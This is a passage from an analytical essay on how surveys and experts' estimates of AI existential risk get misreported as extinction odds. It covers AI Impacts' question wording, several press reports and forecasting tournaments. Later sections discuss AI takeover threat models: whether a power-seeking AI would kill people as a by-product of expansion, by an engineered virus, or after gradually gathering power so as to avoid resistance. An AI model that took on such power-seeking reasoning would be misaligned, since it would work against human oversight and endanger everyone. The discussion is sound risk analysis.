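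In Britain, Andy Burnham's government has mostly talked about security and control. When Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked Burnham about it in Parliament. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Burnham agreed that AI "poses risks to our national security" and added that it could also help keep people safer. Davey had asked about a warning of human extinction, but Burnham's answer could also have applied to lesser threats such as cyberattacks.

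Burnham gave a stronger warning to a committee of MPs on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI is advancing towards systems that could "build themselves without human control" and that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". He asked countries to agree on a core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The text doesn't mention extinction. Sunak had quoted the 2023 statement in full when he raised the possibility of losing control, but Burnham presented loss of control as a danger in its own right.

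Burnham also had the government's AI Security Institute publish a letter that had briefed him on the risks. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes the letter's warning that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", which the institute's leaders called highly uncertain. They expected "potentially significant consequences for harm", a phrase that could mean anything from a bad cyberattack to human extinction. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) used Burnham's terms, reporting that AI "could outpace human control".

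Nobody could mistake any of this for a probability of extinction. But a listener who knew nothing about AI wouldn't have learned from Burnham's remarks that some of the people building it think it might kill everyone, so talk of control can leave out too much as well. Talk of control also doesn't specify which humans keep it. A dictator whose AI systems obeyed every order would satisfy Burnham's core principle as he worded it, even if the dictator's regime lasted forever. Burnham seems to have had something better in mind, since he also said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public".

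## What surveys and experts were asked, and how their answers were reported

People have repeated other broad estimates, besides Ord's one in six, as the odds of extinction. Many press reports about what AI researchers expect go back to a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. In its published rounds for 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts never asked for the probability of extinction alone.

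### What AI Impacts asked

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers to assume that AI will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for the worst category was 5%. Because extinction was only an example of an extremely bad effect, a researcher who feared a permanent dictatorship would probably have included it in the same category.

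AI Impacts repeated the survey six years later as the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. It contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. The median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was still 5%, but 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero.

AI Impacts also gave some respondents a more specific question to find out what they meant by "extremely bad". In one version, respondents estimated how likely "future AI advances" were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In another, they estimated how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same thing. In 2023 AI Impacts added a third version, which repeated the first with a limit of 100 years.

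The 2023 round was much larger. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, or 15%. The results for the three versions appear in Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*:

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | 2022: answers, median, mean | 2023: answers, median, mean |
|---|---|---|
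| Future AI advances | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | – | 655, 5%, 14.4% |

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, noticed that these medians were close to the 5% for "extremely bad". In AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* she guessed that many of the "extremely bad" answers referred to disasters on the level of human extinction. She may be right, but the new questions also covered disempowerment, so they couldn't show how many respondents had extinction in mind. Someone who worried only about disempowerment could have answered 5% both times.

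The second row of the table is odd. Losing control of AI is one way for AI advances to cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. In 2022 AI Impacts suggested that this was either noise or the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to find a specific story more likely than the general case that contains it. Noise became a less plausible explanation in 2023, when the same thing happened with far more answers. The gap between the two means was 3.2 percentage points, and the standard error of that gap is

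√(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2

so the gap is about 2.7 standard errors wide. The researchers evidently didn't treat the questions as logic exercises. Some of them may have read as far as "human extinction" and answered about that, in which case a newspaper that dropped the rest of the question would have reported those people correctly. Nobody knows how many did.

In 2023 the mean probability for "extremely bad" was 9%, lower than the mean for any of the three questions about extinction or disempowerment, although "extremely bad" sounds at least as broad. Dividing 100% among five categories may have lowered the number. Some respondents may also have expected humanity to lose power permanently without considering that extremely bad. If so, their answers to the three questions would be especially poor evidence about extinction, which would count against the newspapers' reports.

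Critics have often objected to the low response rate. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that 15% is normal for a survey that large, that the invitation did not mention risk, and that 95% of the people who answered one question reached the end. She also found the same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people strongly worried about AI can't have produced the overall median.

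This answers the concern about bias well, but it doesn't make the 5% estimate precise. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some other unlikely events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than the others did.

### "As bad as human extinction"

In their abstract, Grace and colleagues summarize the answers with the phrase "outcomes as bad as human extinction". Depending on the question, 37.8% to 51.4% of the researchers put the chance of such outcomes at 10% or more. The phrase is a reasonable way to shorten "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", since it makes clear that other outcomes count. It fits the 37.8% figure less well, because that figure comes from the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, and a respondent could consider a future extremely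 bad but not as bad as extinction.

They are less careful elsewhere, putting the three questions under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" and captioning the table of results as estimates of "the probability that AI causes human extinction". The table includes the full wording, so nobody who read it closely would be misled, but a journalist in a hurry could easily copy the caption.

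The problem goes back to the first announcement of the 2022 results, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* In it, Grace (2022) wrote that the median probability of "x-risk" from humans failing to control AI was 10%, "weirdly more than median chance of human extinction from AI in general". The footnotes show that both questions were about extinction or disempowerment. A reader complained that she had used two terms in one sentence for exactly the same thing.

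In the October 2025 FAQ, Grace explained that AI Impacts had included disempowerment because it was interested in "scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity", whether or not everyone died. She admitted that this left unclear how likely respondents thought literal extinction was. She thought the difference doesn't matter for many purposes. But if many respondents had other catastrophes in mind, she wrote, it "can be misleading" to simplify the result to a "risk of extinction", partly because the word "extinction" may make people think of different causes.

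That is close to the view that "extinction" is a fair simplification except when reporting the numbers. Grace had also run another round in 2024 and said the results were coming soon.

### The essay, the talk and the headlines

AI Impacts lists a March 2023 New York Times essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two critics of the technology industry, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, among the notable citations of its 2022 survey. The three reported that half of those surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Harris and Raskin said in "The AI Dilemma", a talk from the same month, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humans go extinct because they can't control AI.

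Harris and Raskin were involved in both versions, so they probably knew the full wording and cut it to fit a slide. The talk still misstated what the researchers had answered. Both versions also implied that the finding came from all 738 respondents, when only 162 of them had answered the question whose median answer was 10%.

The 2023 results got far more coverage. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described the headlines of early January 2024 as "variations on one theme", a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. A typical example is Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, whose opening sentence gives a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". That is wrong because it leaves out disempowerment and because the median for the question about losing control was 10%.

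IT Brew (2024) came closer to the original wording, giving 5% as the chance of "future AI advances causing human extinction", but left out the rest of the question, which begins "or similarly". The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) used "extinction" in the headline and the vaguer "extinction-level event" in the text.

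Other outlets conveyed the question accurately. IFLScience quoted it in full, and DailyAI wrote of outcomes "as severe as human extinction". DailyAI also reproduced a post in which AI Impacts had given the result as "human extinction or similar". Adding "or similar" would have been enough to make the shorter reports accurate.

Several of these reports also mislabeled the statistic. IT Brew called the 5% an average and IFLScience called it a mean, but it is a median, and the means were between 14% and 19%. The means would have been more alarming, so carelessness seems a better explanation than exaggeration for most of this coverage.

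Academic papers have also been inconsistent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years", but later warns that people use "doom" to mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) keeps the comparison to extinction, referring to "consequences as serious as human extinction". *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) accurately quotes the 2022 result for "extremely bad" outcomes, but the same table describes Ord's estimates as odds of human extinction.

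### Surveys from 2026

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at an event at Harvard, with a question adapted from AI Impacts. It keeps both parts of the outcome, "extinction or severe disempowerment". The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers surveyed in 2023. People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are likely to be worried about it, and the question had changed slightly, so the difference isn't evidence that experts' estimates have tripled.

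In the week of Hubinger's warning, Axios printed a chart from a different kind of survey. A group at MIT and the University of Queensland had asked experts how likely various kinds of "catastrophic harm" from AI were between 2025 and 2030. Dangerous AI capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5%, and false information lowest, at 12.8%. "Catastrophic" must cover disasters much smaller than extinction here, since nobody expects false information to kill everyone within five years. The chart is labelled correctly, but the article it appears in is headlined "Here's how AI could kill us all".

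Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, writes that more than half of the AI researchers in the latest survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is an opinion about policy, which researchers could hold because they worry about extinction, disempowerment or something less drastic.

### Estimates by individuals and organisations

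Joseph Carlsmith's estimate is unusually easy to interpret, because he showed how he had built it. In a 2021 draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. He multiplied six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level (65%).
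2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than flawed ones that look attractive (40%).
4. Some of the flawed systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

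None of the steps in Carlsmith's argument requires anyone to die, except perhaps step 4, which involves damage. His 5% is an estimate of the chance of disempowerment, reduced slightly to allow for the possibility that disempowerment turns out all right. He was unsure of the figure, giving a range of 0.1% to 40%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The original 5% happens to match the AI Impacts median, but neither figure is an estimate of the chance of extinction.

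When Carlsmith published his draft, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, complained that people in effective altruism tended to give the public numbers that were too low. One of his examples was 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 had put the risk of "a severe, even existential catastrophe" from AI within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. This estimate includes severe catastrophes that are not existential, so even if it is right, the chance of extinction could be well below 1%.

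Bensinger thought that specialists were much more worried. In 2017 he wrote that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would give a more than 10% chance that researchers would fail to solve some technical problem, resulting in "a permanent and drastic reduction in the amount of value in our future". He based this on private correspondence, not a poll, and another researcher offered to bet against him. Bensinger then ran a small survey with two similar questions, and the median answers from the 44 people who replied were 20% and 30%. He called these outcomes existential catastrophes, which fits Bostrom's definition, but the figures aren't estimates of extinction risk, since most of the future's value could be lost while people lived on.

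The press usually gives much less explanation for the figures it attributes to famous people. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton put his estimate at 10–20% in August 2026, and that he told CNN such numbers are "just making a wild guess". It gives Elon Musk's estimate as about 20%. The article labels both figures p(doom) without specifying which outcomes Hinton or Musk had in mind.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents Wikipedia's list of p(doom) figures as estimates of "the risk of human extinction", although its own footnote quotes Wikipedia's definition, which is about "existentially catastrophic outcomes". It doesn't justify this change. It also gives Hinton's figure as 50%, which needed explaining. In 2024 Hinton had said that his independent impression was above 50%, but that he came down to 10–20% once he took other people's opinions into account.

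Shendruk made the same change to Dario Amodei's figure, which was for the chance of things going "really, really badly". Axios gives his range as a 10–25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome", which is about as specific as Amodei's own wording.

In March 2024, the consultancy Gladstone AI produced a report, commissioned by the US State Department, which warned that advanced AI could in the worst case threaten the human species with extinction. The report also included informal estimates from staff at leading AI companies, who put the chance of an AI incident with global and irreversible effects in 2024 at between 4% and 20%. Such an incident could be anything from extinction to a permanent change in the balance of power, so these figures are not estimates of extinction risk alone.

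Headlines can also turn a broader warning into one about extinction without giving a number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano does think that people could die as a result, but in that quote he was warning about loss of control. The headline describes Hubinger's warning correctly, as does CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, because Hubinger's estimate was for extinction.

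### A narrow word with a broad definition

A specialist can also choose a word that sounds like extinction and define it as something else. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, define P(doom) in their abstract as the probability that AI will destroy humanity. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. If powerful AI arrives anyway, it might have goals that keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each had an even chance of failing once the earlier ones had failed, the result would be

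P(doom) = 0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

This 6% covers more than extinction, though someone who had read only the abstract would take it as the chance of extinction. In their introduction, Cappelen and colleagues explain that humanity also fails to survive, in their sense, if its population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years, or if AI becomes so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They don't count futures in which AI systems hold political control but allow people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives as failures to survive.

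Carlsmith would probably count many of those futures as catastrophes. He also looked ahead about fifty years, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand. Their 6% and his 5% look like agreement, but they describe different events over very different periods. Cappelen and colleagues point out that a stricter notion of doom has a lower probability, and invite readers to substitute their own.

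### How many cases dropped the broader outcomes

The table sorts 23 cases by whether the person reporting a figure kept outcomes that people could survive.

| Case | What the figure was for | How it was reported | Survivable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, table caption | Extinction or similar disempowerment: medians 5%, 10%, 5% | "human extinction" | Dropped |
| "The AI Dilemma" | The same: half gave at least 10% | Humans go extinct | Dropped |
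| Gizmodo | The same: median 5% | "wipe out humanity" | Dropped |
| IT Brew | The same: median 5% | "causing human extinction" | Dropped |
| Washington Examiner | Extremely bad outcomes or similar: 5% or more | "risk of extinction" | Dropped |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Extinction or similar disempowerment: mean 14.4% | "extinction risk" | Dropped |
| *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* | Hinton's p(doom): 50% | "human extinction" | Dropped |
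| Shendruk | Amodei, things going "really, really badly": 10–25% | Human extinction | Dropped |
| Grace and colleagues, abstract | All four AI Impacts questions: 37.8–51.4% gave at least 10% | "as bad as human extinction" | Kept |
| Harari, Harris and Raskin | Extinction or similar disempowerment: half gave at least 10% | Both outcomes | Kept |
| IFLScience | The same: median 5% | Full question | Kept |
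| DailyAI | All four questions: 37.8–51.4% gave at least 10% | "as severe as human extinction" | Kept |
| *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* | The same | "as serious as human extinction" | Kept |
| *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* | Extremely bad outcomes: median 5% | "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | Kept |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Extinction or severe disempowerment: mean 50.5% | Both outcomes | Kept |
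| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe by 2070: 5% | Existential catastrophe | Kept |
| 80,000 Hours | Severe or existential catastrophe: 1–10% | The same | Kept |
| Bensinger | Drastic loss of future value: more than 10% | Existential catastrophe | Kept |
| Axios on Amodei | Things going "really, really badly": 10–25% | "catastrophic outcome" | Kept |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy | "destroyed", defined in the introduction | Kept |
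| Axios on Hinton | No outcome given: 10–20% | p(doom) | Unclear |
| Axios on Musk | No outcome given: about 20% | p(doom) | Unclear |
| Gladstone AI | Global and irreversible effects: 4–20% | The same | Unclear |

Eight of the 23 cases leave out the broader outcomes, twelve keep them, and three are unclear. The cases aren't a random sample, so they don't give an error rate, but they show that Ord's figure wasn't the only one changed in this way. Five of the eight omissions were in news stories, commentary or a talk for a general audience. Most people describing their own estimates or surveys included the broader outcomes. The main exception is the caption by Grace and colleagues, though their abstract does include them. The three unclear cases can't be resolved unless Hinton, Musk and the company staff who spoke to Gladstone explain which outcomes they were counting.

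## How much of the estimated risk is extinction

A headline that reports existential catastrophe as extinction is more misleading when extinction makes up less of the estimated risk. Most of the estimates that newspapers quote don't separate extinction from other existential catastrophes. A few forecasters have given separate figures, and they disagree mainly about what AI systems would do with people who no longer posed a threat to them.

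### Christiano's separate figures

Paul Christiano published guesses about AI risk in 2023, after people misinterpreted numbers he had quoted on a podcast. He distinguished dying from having a bad future, and thought there was a good chance of a bad future without extinction.

| Outcome | Christiano's guess |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, because of a takeover | 11% |
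| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, for other reasons | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. The 46% consists of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths without a takeover, and another 15% for outcomes such as a permanent dystopia or "driving ourselves crazy".

The two rows about most humans dying add up to 20%, and are the closest he came to an estimate of extinction. "Most" meant more than half, so on his figures the chance of literal extinction within those ten years is at most 20%. The extinction share is then at most

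0.20 / 0.46 ≈ 43%

The chance of extinction could be higher over a longer period, since a takeover might kill everyone slowly. But a newspaper that reported Christiano's 46% as the chance that everyone dies within ten years would at least double the chance his estimates imply. Adding that AI would do the killing would make the report less accurate still, because some of the 9% is for wars or terrorism during a period of rapid change, which he wouldn't describe as dying "from AI".

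He told readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", and said that he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. One reader replied with a rough estimate of 31% for doom. This reader expected many humans to live reasonable lives in about half of the takeovers, and so put the chance of everyone dying at 15–20%. Extinction would then make up about half to two thirds of the reader's doom estimate. The reader suspected that the two people's numbers looked similar mostly because such numbers contain little information.

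Christiano thought it mattered whether the chance that everyone literally dies is 10%, 50% or 90%, but that the answer made little difference to what he should work on. This supports using "extinction" as shorthand when arguing for research on the problem, but not when reporting his 46% estimate.

### Why an AI might spare people

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers what would follow if AI systems acted egregiously against their developers' intentions and seized effectively all power. In that case, he expects about half of the people then alive to die, and puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25%. He counts it as extinction if the takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years.

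Greenblatt agrees with the pessimists that AI systems with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would kill them, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion, for instance by boiling the oceans or taking the Earth apart for materials. But he thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources that the AI systems could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even a tiny amount might therefore spare them, although it might put them in shelters on a planet it had otherwise destroyed.

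It could have a motive to do so for two reasons. Its training might leave it with some slight concern for people, or someone else might reward it for keeping them alive. Greenblatt has in mind aliens that the AI later meets, and also "acausal trade", in which agents that can never communicate cooperate by predicting what the others would do. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive of one kind or the other. He also sees about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI is impatient, or is racing against other AI systems, or simply never gets round to it. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is then

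0.85 × (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.7

People might still die for other reasons. Killing them might make the takeover easier, or the AI might have picked up some goal in training that involves doing terrible things to humans. Greenblatt estimates the chance of extinction from each cause, given a takeover:

| Cause | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| AI that actively wants to kill people or do something equivalent to them | 4% |
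| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone | 5% |

These come to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected death toll is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half of humanity. Christiano's figures also imply that about half of takeovers would kill most people. If Christiano agreed with Greenblatt that only a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, his 22% for takeover would include about 5.5% for extinction. Adding the whole 9% for deaths without a takeover gives 14.5%, which is a little under a third of his 46%.

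Greenblatt's 25% is itself easy to misreport, because it assumes that a takeover has happened. A reader asked him to say so in his conclusion, in case people skimming it came away with the wrong number, and he added the condition to the version on the forum where they were talking. The same passage on Redwood Research's own blog still says only that there is "a ~25% chance of extinction", though the condition appears earlier in the piece. To get an overall probability, one has to multiply by the chance of a takeover. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the organisation, mostly agrees with Greenblatt about the death toll, and has put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. Together these give

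0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09

so about a 9% chance of a takeover in the next ten years that leads to extinction, though the last deaths might come long afterwards. Anyone who reported his 35% as the odds of extinction would be too high by a factor of four.

### Whether a little concern would be enough

Several readers thought Greenblatt had made survival look too easy. One, in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI might similarly prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, yet let them die to gain one more galaxy, because even a billionth of the reachable universe is an enormous amount of resources.

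Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI will give up a small fraction of what it has no matter how much it could do with that fraction. He said that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get an extra galaxy. His critics thought this was true of humans but saw little reason to expect it of a superintelligence. Another reader gave at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would have even a little of the kind of caring Greenblatt's argument depends on, compared with his 85% for a motive of some kind.

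How much of the risk is extinction depends mainly on whether AI systems would have the kind of concern Greenblatt describes. If they would, most takeovers might leave survivors; otherwise, nearly all might end in extinction. Evidence about current AI systems can't settle this, because they have never had the chance to gain a galaxy's resources by sacrificing humanity.

Other readers argued that killing people would be the safest way for an AI to take power. They said an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to worry about people launching missiles or building a rival AI, and could kill them with an engineered virus once it had enough robots to replace human workers. Greenblatt noted that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Readers replied that coup leaders want people to rule over, whereas an AI wouldn't need any, and their reply seems more convincing. Greenblatt had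 a stronger argument that an AI might accumulate power gradually. A massacre would then only provoke resistance before the AI was ready, and once it was ready, it would have nothing to gain from one.

He became somewhat more pessimistic after further reflection. He now put the chance that industrial expansion kills most people, or does something about as bad to them, at perhaps 35%, and the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at perhaps 25%. If that 25% replaces the 15% in his original breakdown, his total for extinction after a takeover rises from a quarter to about a third.

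Some of Greenblatt's uncertainty was about what counts as extinction. An AI might scan people's brains and run them as computer programs without asking, because this would take fewer resources than looking after their bodies. Greenblatt doesn't count this as death if the people would be fine with it after thinking it over. One reader pointed out that many religious people would find it more frightening than dying. A forecaster who did count it as death could agree with Greenblatt about what the AI would do and still give a higher probability of extinction.

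### The argument that everyone would die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. The core of their argument, as Soares put it on the podcast Clearer Thinking, is that if AI systems don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

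Greenblatt would agree with that sentence. The disagreement is about AI systems that care slightly, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to the book. They doubt that an AI would pick up a preference for people's welfare just because the idea appears in its training data, and they argue that even if it did, its other preferences would distort this one. They point out that people who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites and the mosquitoes that kill children. Similarly, they think an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to change some things about it.

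They also argue that an AI could satisfy a preference for "free people getting what they want" in many ways that people would hate. It might grant every wish without safeguards, and humanity would end the first time someone wished for that. It might govern people forever by the values of the 2020s, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes. In their view, caring about humans in the right way is a small target, and developers who rush to build superintelligence will probably miss it.

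This is a strong argument that slight concern wouldn't produce a *good* future, but it less clearly shows that everyone would die. In several of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, people survive, either under permanent bad government or as digital minds that some early dictator rules until the stars burn out. Those outcomes are existential catastrophes without extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the examples aren't predictions, and that they don't expect events to start down this path at all. They consider even a "terrarium" of happy humans unlikely, and would regard it as a tragedy on a cosmic scale. But someone who accepts only the argument about distorted preferences has reason to raise her estimate of existential catastrophe, and much less reason to raise the share of it that is extinction.

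The comments on an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, contain much the same disagreement. One reader responded to the post's question of why an AI would "leave clever antagonists at your rear" by saying that a takeover might well kill billions of people, but with "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". In another discussion, a participant expected a takeover to kill about 89% of people, but also gave a 63% chance that superintelligence would kill less than 1% of the population. Someone can therefore be fairly hopeful about avoiding a takeover and still expect one to kill most people.

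Nearly all of the risk that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is extinction, so they mean the word literally. Their use of it doesn't show what Christiano, Greenblatt or Ord believe.

### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. About half were subject experts and half were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events a year or two ahead. According to Hadshar, writing with the institute, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and the probability that it would cause extinction, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000.

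| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, AI catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, AI extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The median estimate for extinction by 2100 is about 18% of the median for catastrophe among the superforecasters, and 25% among the experts. The tournament defined catastrophe by the number of deaths, not by the loss of humanity's potential, so these ratios don't measure extinction's share of existential risk. They suggest only that both groups think a disaster could easily kill a tenth of humanity without killing nearly everyone.

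Some of their reasons support that reading. Forecasters who doubted that AI would cause extinction said that the logistics would be extremely difficult, and that an AI would have little incentive to hunt down the millions of people who live in remote places. A reader noticed that these arguments apply to extinction and not to losing control, and guessed that the same people's estimate of existential risk would fall between the two medians. It might well be higher than both. Christiano, for example, gives a 46% chance of an irreversibly worse future, more than double his 20% for most people dying.

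The tournament doesn't show which group to believe. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly moved either side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The forecasts also date from 2022, and many participants doubted that very advanced AI would arrive soon. When the institute later asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose to 1% among superforecasters and 6% among the experts.

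*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the institute also asked about extinction from any cause, and that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%. Hadshar lists Ord's one in six beside these totals, in a column correctly labelled existential catastrophe, and notes that his definition is broader. Dividing 6% by 16.7% does not show that extinction makes up about a third of Ord's estimate, because the two numbers come from different people and Ord may simply be more worried.

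### A narrower "existential catastrophe"

The institute followed up in 2023 with a smaller project, in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks trying to find the source of their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 as 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

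These figures cover a narrower outcome than Ord's. "Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which either the world economy or the human population would stay tiny for at least a million years. It excluded dystopias. Rosenberg said the team wanted something closer to Ord's definition, but couldn't find a satisfactory way to specify when humanity's potential would be gone.

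Greenblatt objected that this covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. He thought that in a typical takeover the economy would grow enormously and the AI systems would keep some humans alive. The worried group may not have agreed, since its median estimate of the chance of more than 60% of people dying within five years was 32%. But a reader who applied Ord's definition to the 20% could underestimate how worried the group was, which is the opposite of the usual mistake.

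The two groups' estimates were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, a major fall in population, and people reporting very low well-being. The worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Their disagreement therefore seems to have been more about how soon things might go wrong and whether everyone would die than about whether AI would eventually do great harm.

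### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. The question was again whether AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, but this time under different assumptions about AI progress. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100. If AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figure is 10%. The summary gives no figure for extinction.

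Another survey, in February 2026, asked prominent people in AI safety and existential risk for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median of 59 answers was 25%. The question combined the two outcomes, as AI Impacts had done, and some respondents objected that permanent disempowerment might not be an existential catastrophe if human values survived. Applying Greenblatt's ratio of a quarter to the whole 25% would give about a 6% chance of extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably attribute nearly all of the 25% to extinction.

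### Applying this to the one in six

Ord's table gives one figure for each danger and doesn't say how much of it is extinction. It isn't clear that he has published such a split anywhere. If *s* is the extinction share, then

P(extinction) = *s* × 1/6

A share of 1/2 gives 1 in 12, and a share of 1/3 gives 1 in 18. Greenblatt's quarter would give 1 in 24, but he was estimating what follows an AI takeover, and Ord's total also covers pandemics and other dangers for which the share might be quite different. A fairer way to use Greenblatt's figure is to apply it only to Ord's one in ten for AI, and to treat everything else in the total as extinction:

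0.10 × 0.25 + (0.167 − 0.10) ≈ 0.09

That puts the risk of extinction at about 1 in 11. This estimate is generous, because the remainder includes dystopia, and engineered pandemics could also lead to a collapse that people survive. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's view of AI and Ord's total of one in six should therefore put extinction at not much more than half of that total.

If the extinction share is above 1/3, calling the whole figure extinction inflates it by less than Ord's factor of three. But the change of wording nearly always pushes the number up, and it comes on top of the margin of error. Suppose the share is 1/3, and allow the same factor of three for the total:

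- The correct figure for extinction is 1 in 18, with a range from 1 in 54 to 1 in 6.
- A reader who hears "a one in six chance of extinction" and remembers the factor of three will think of a range from 1 in 18 to 1 in 2.

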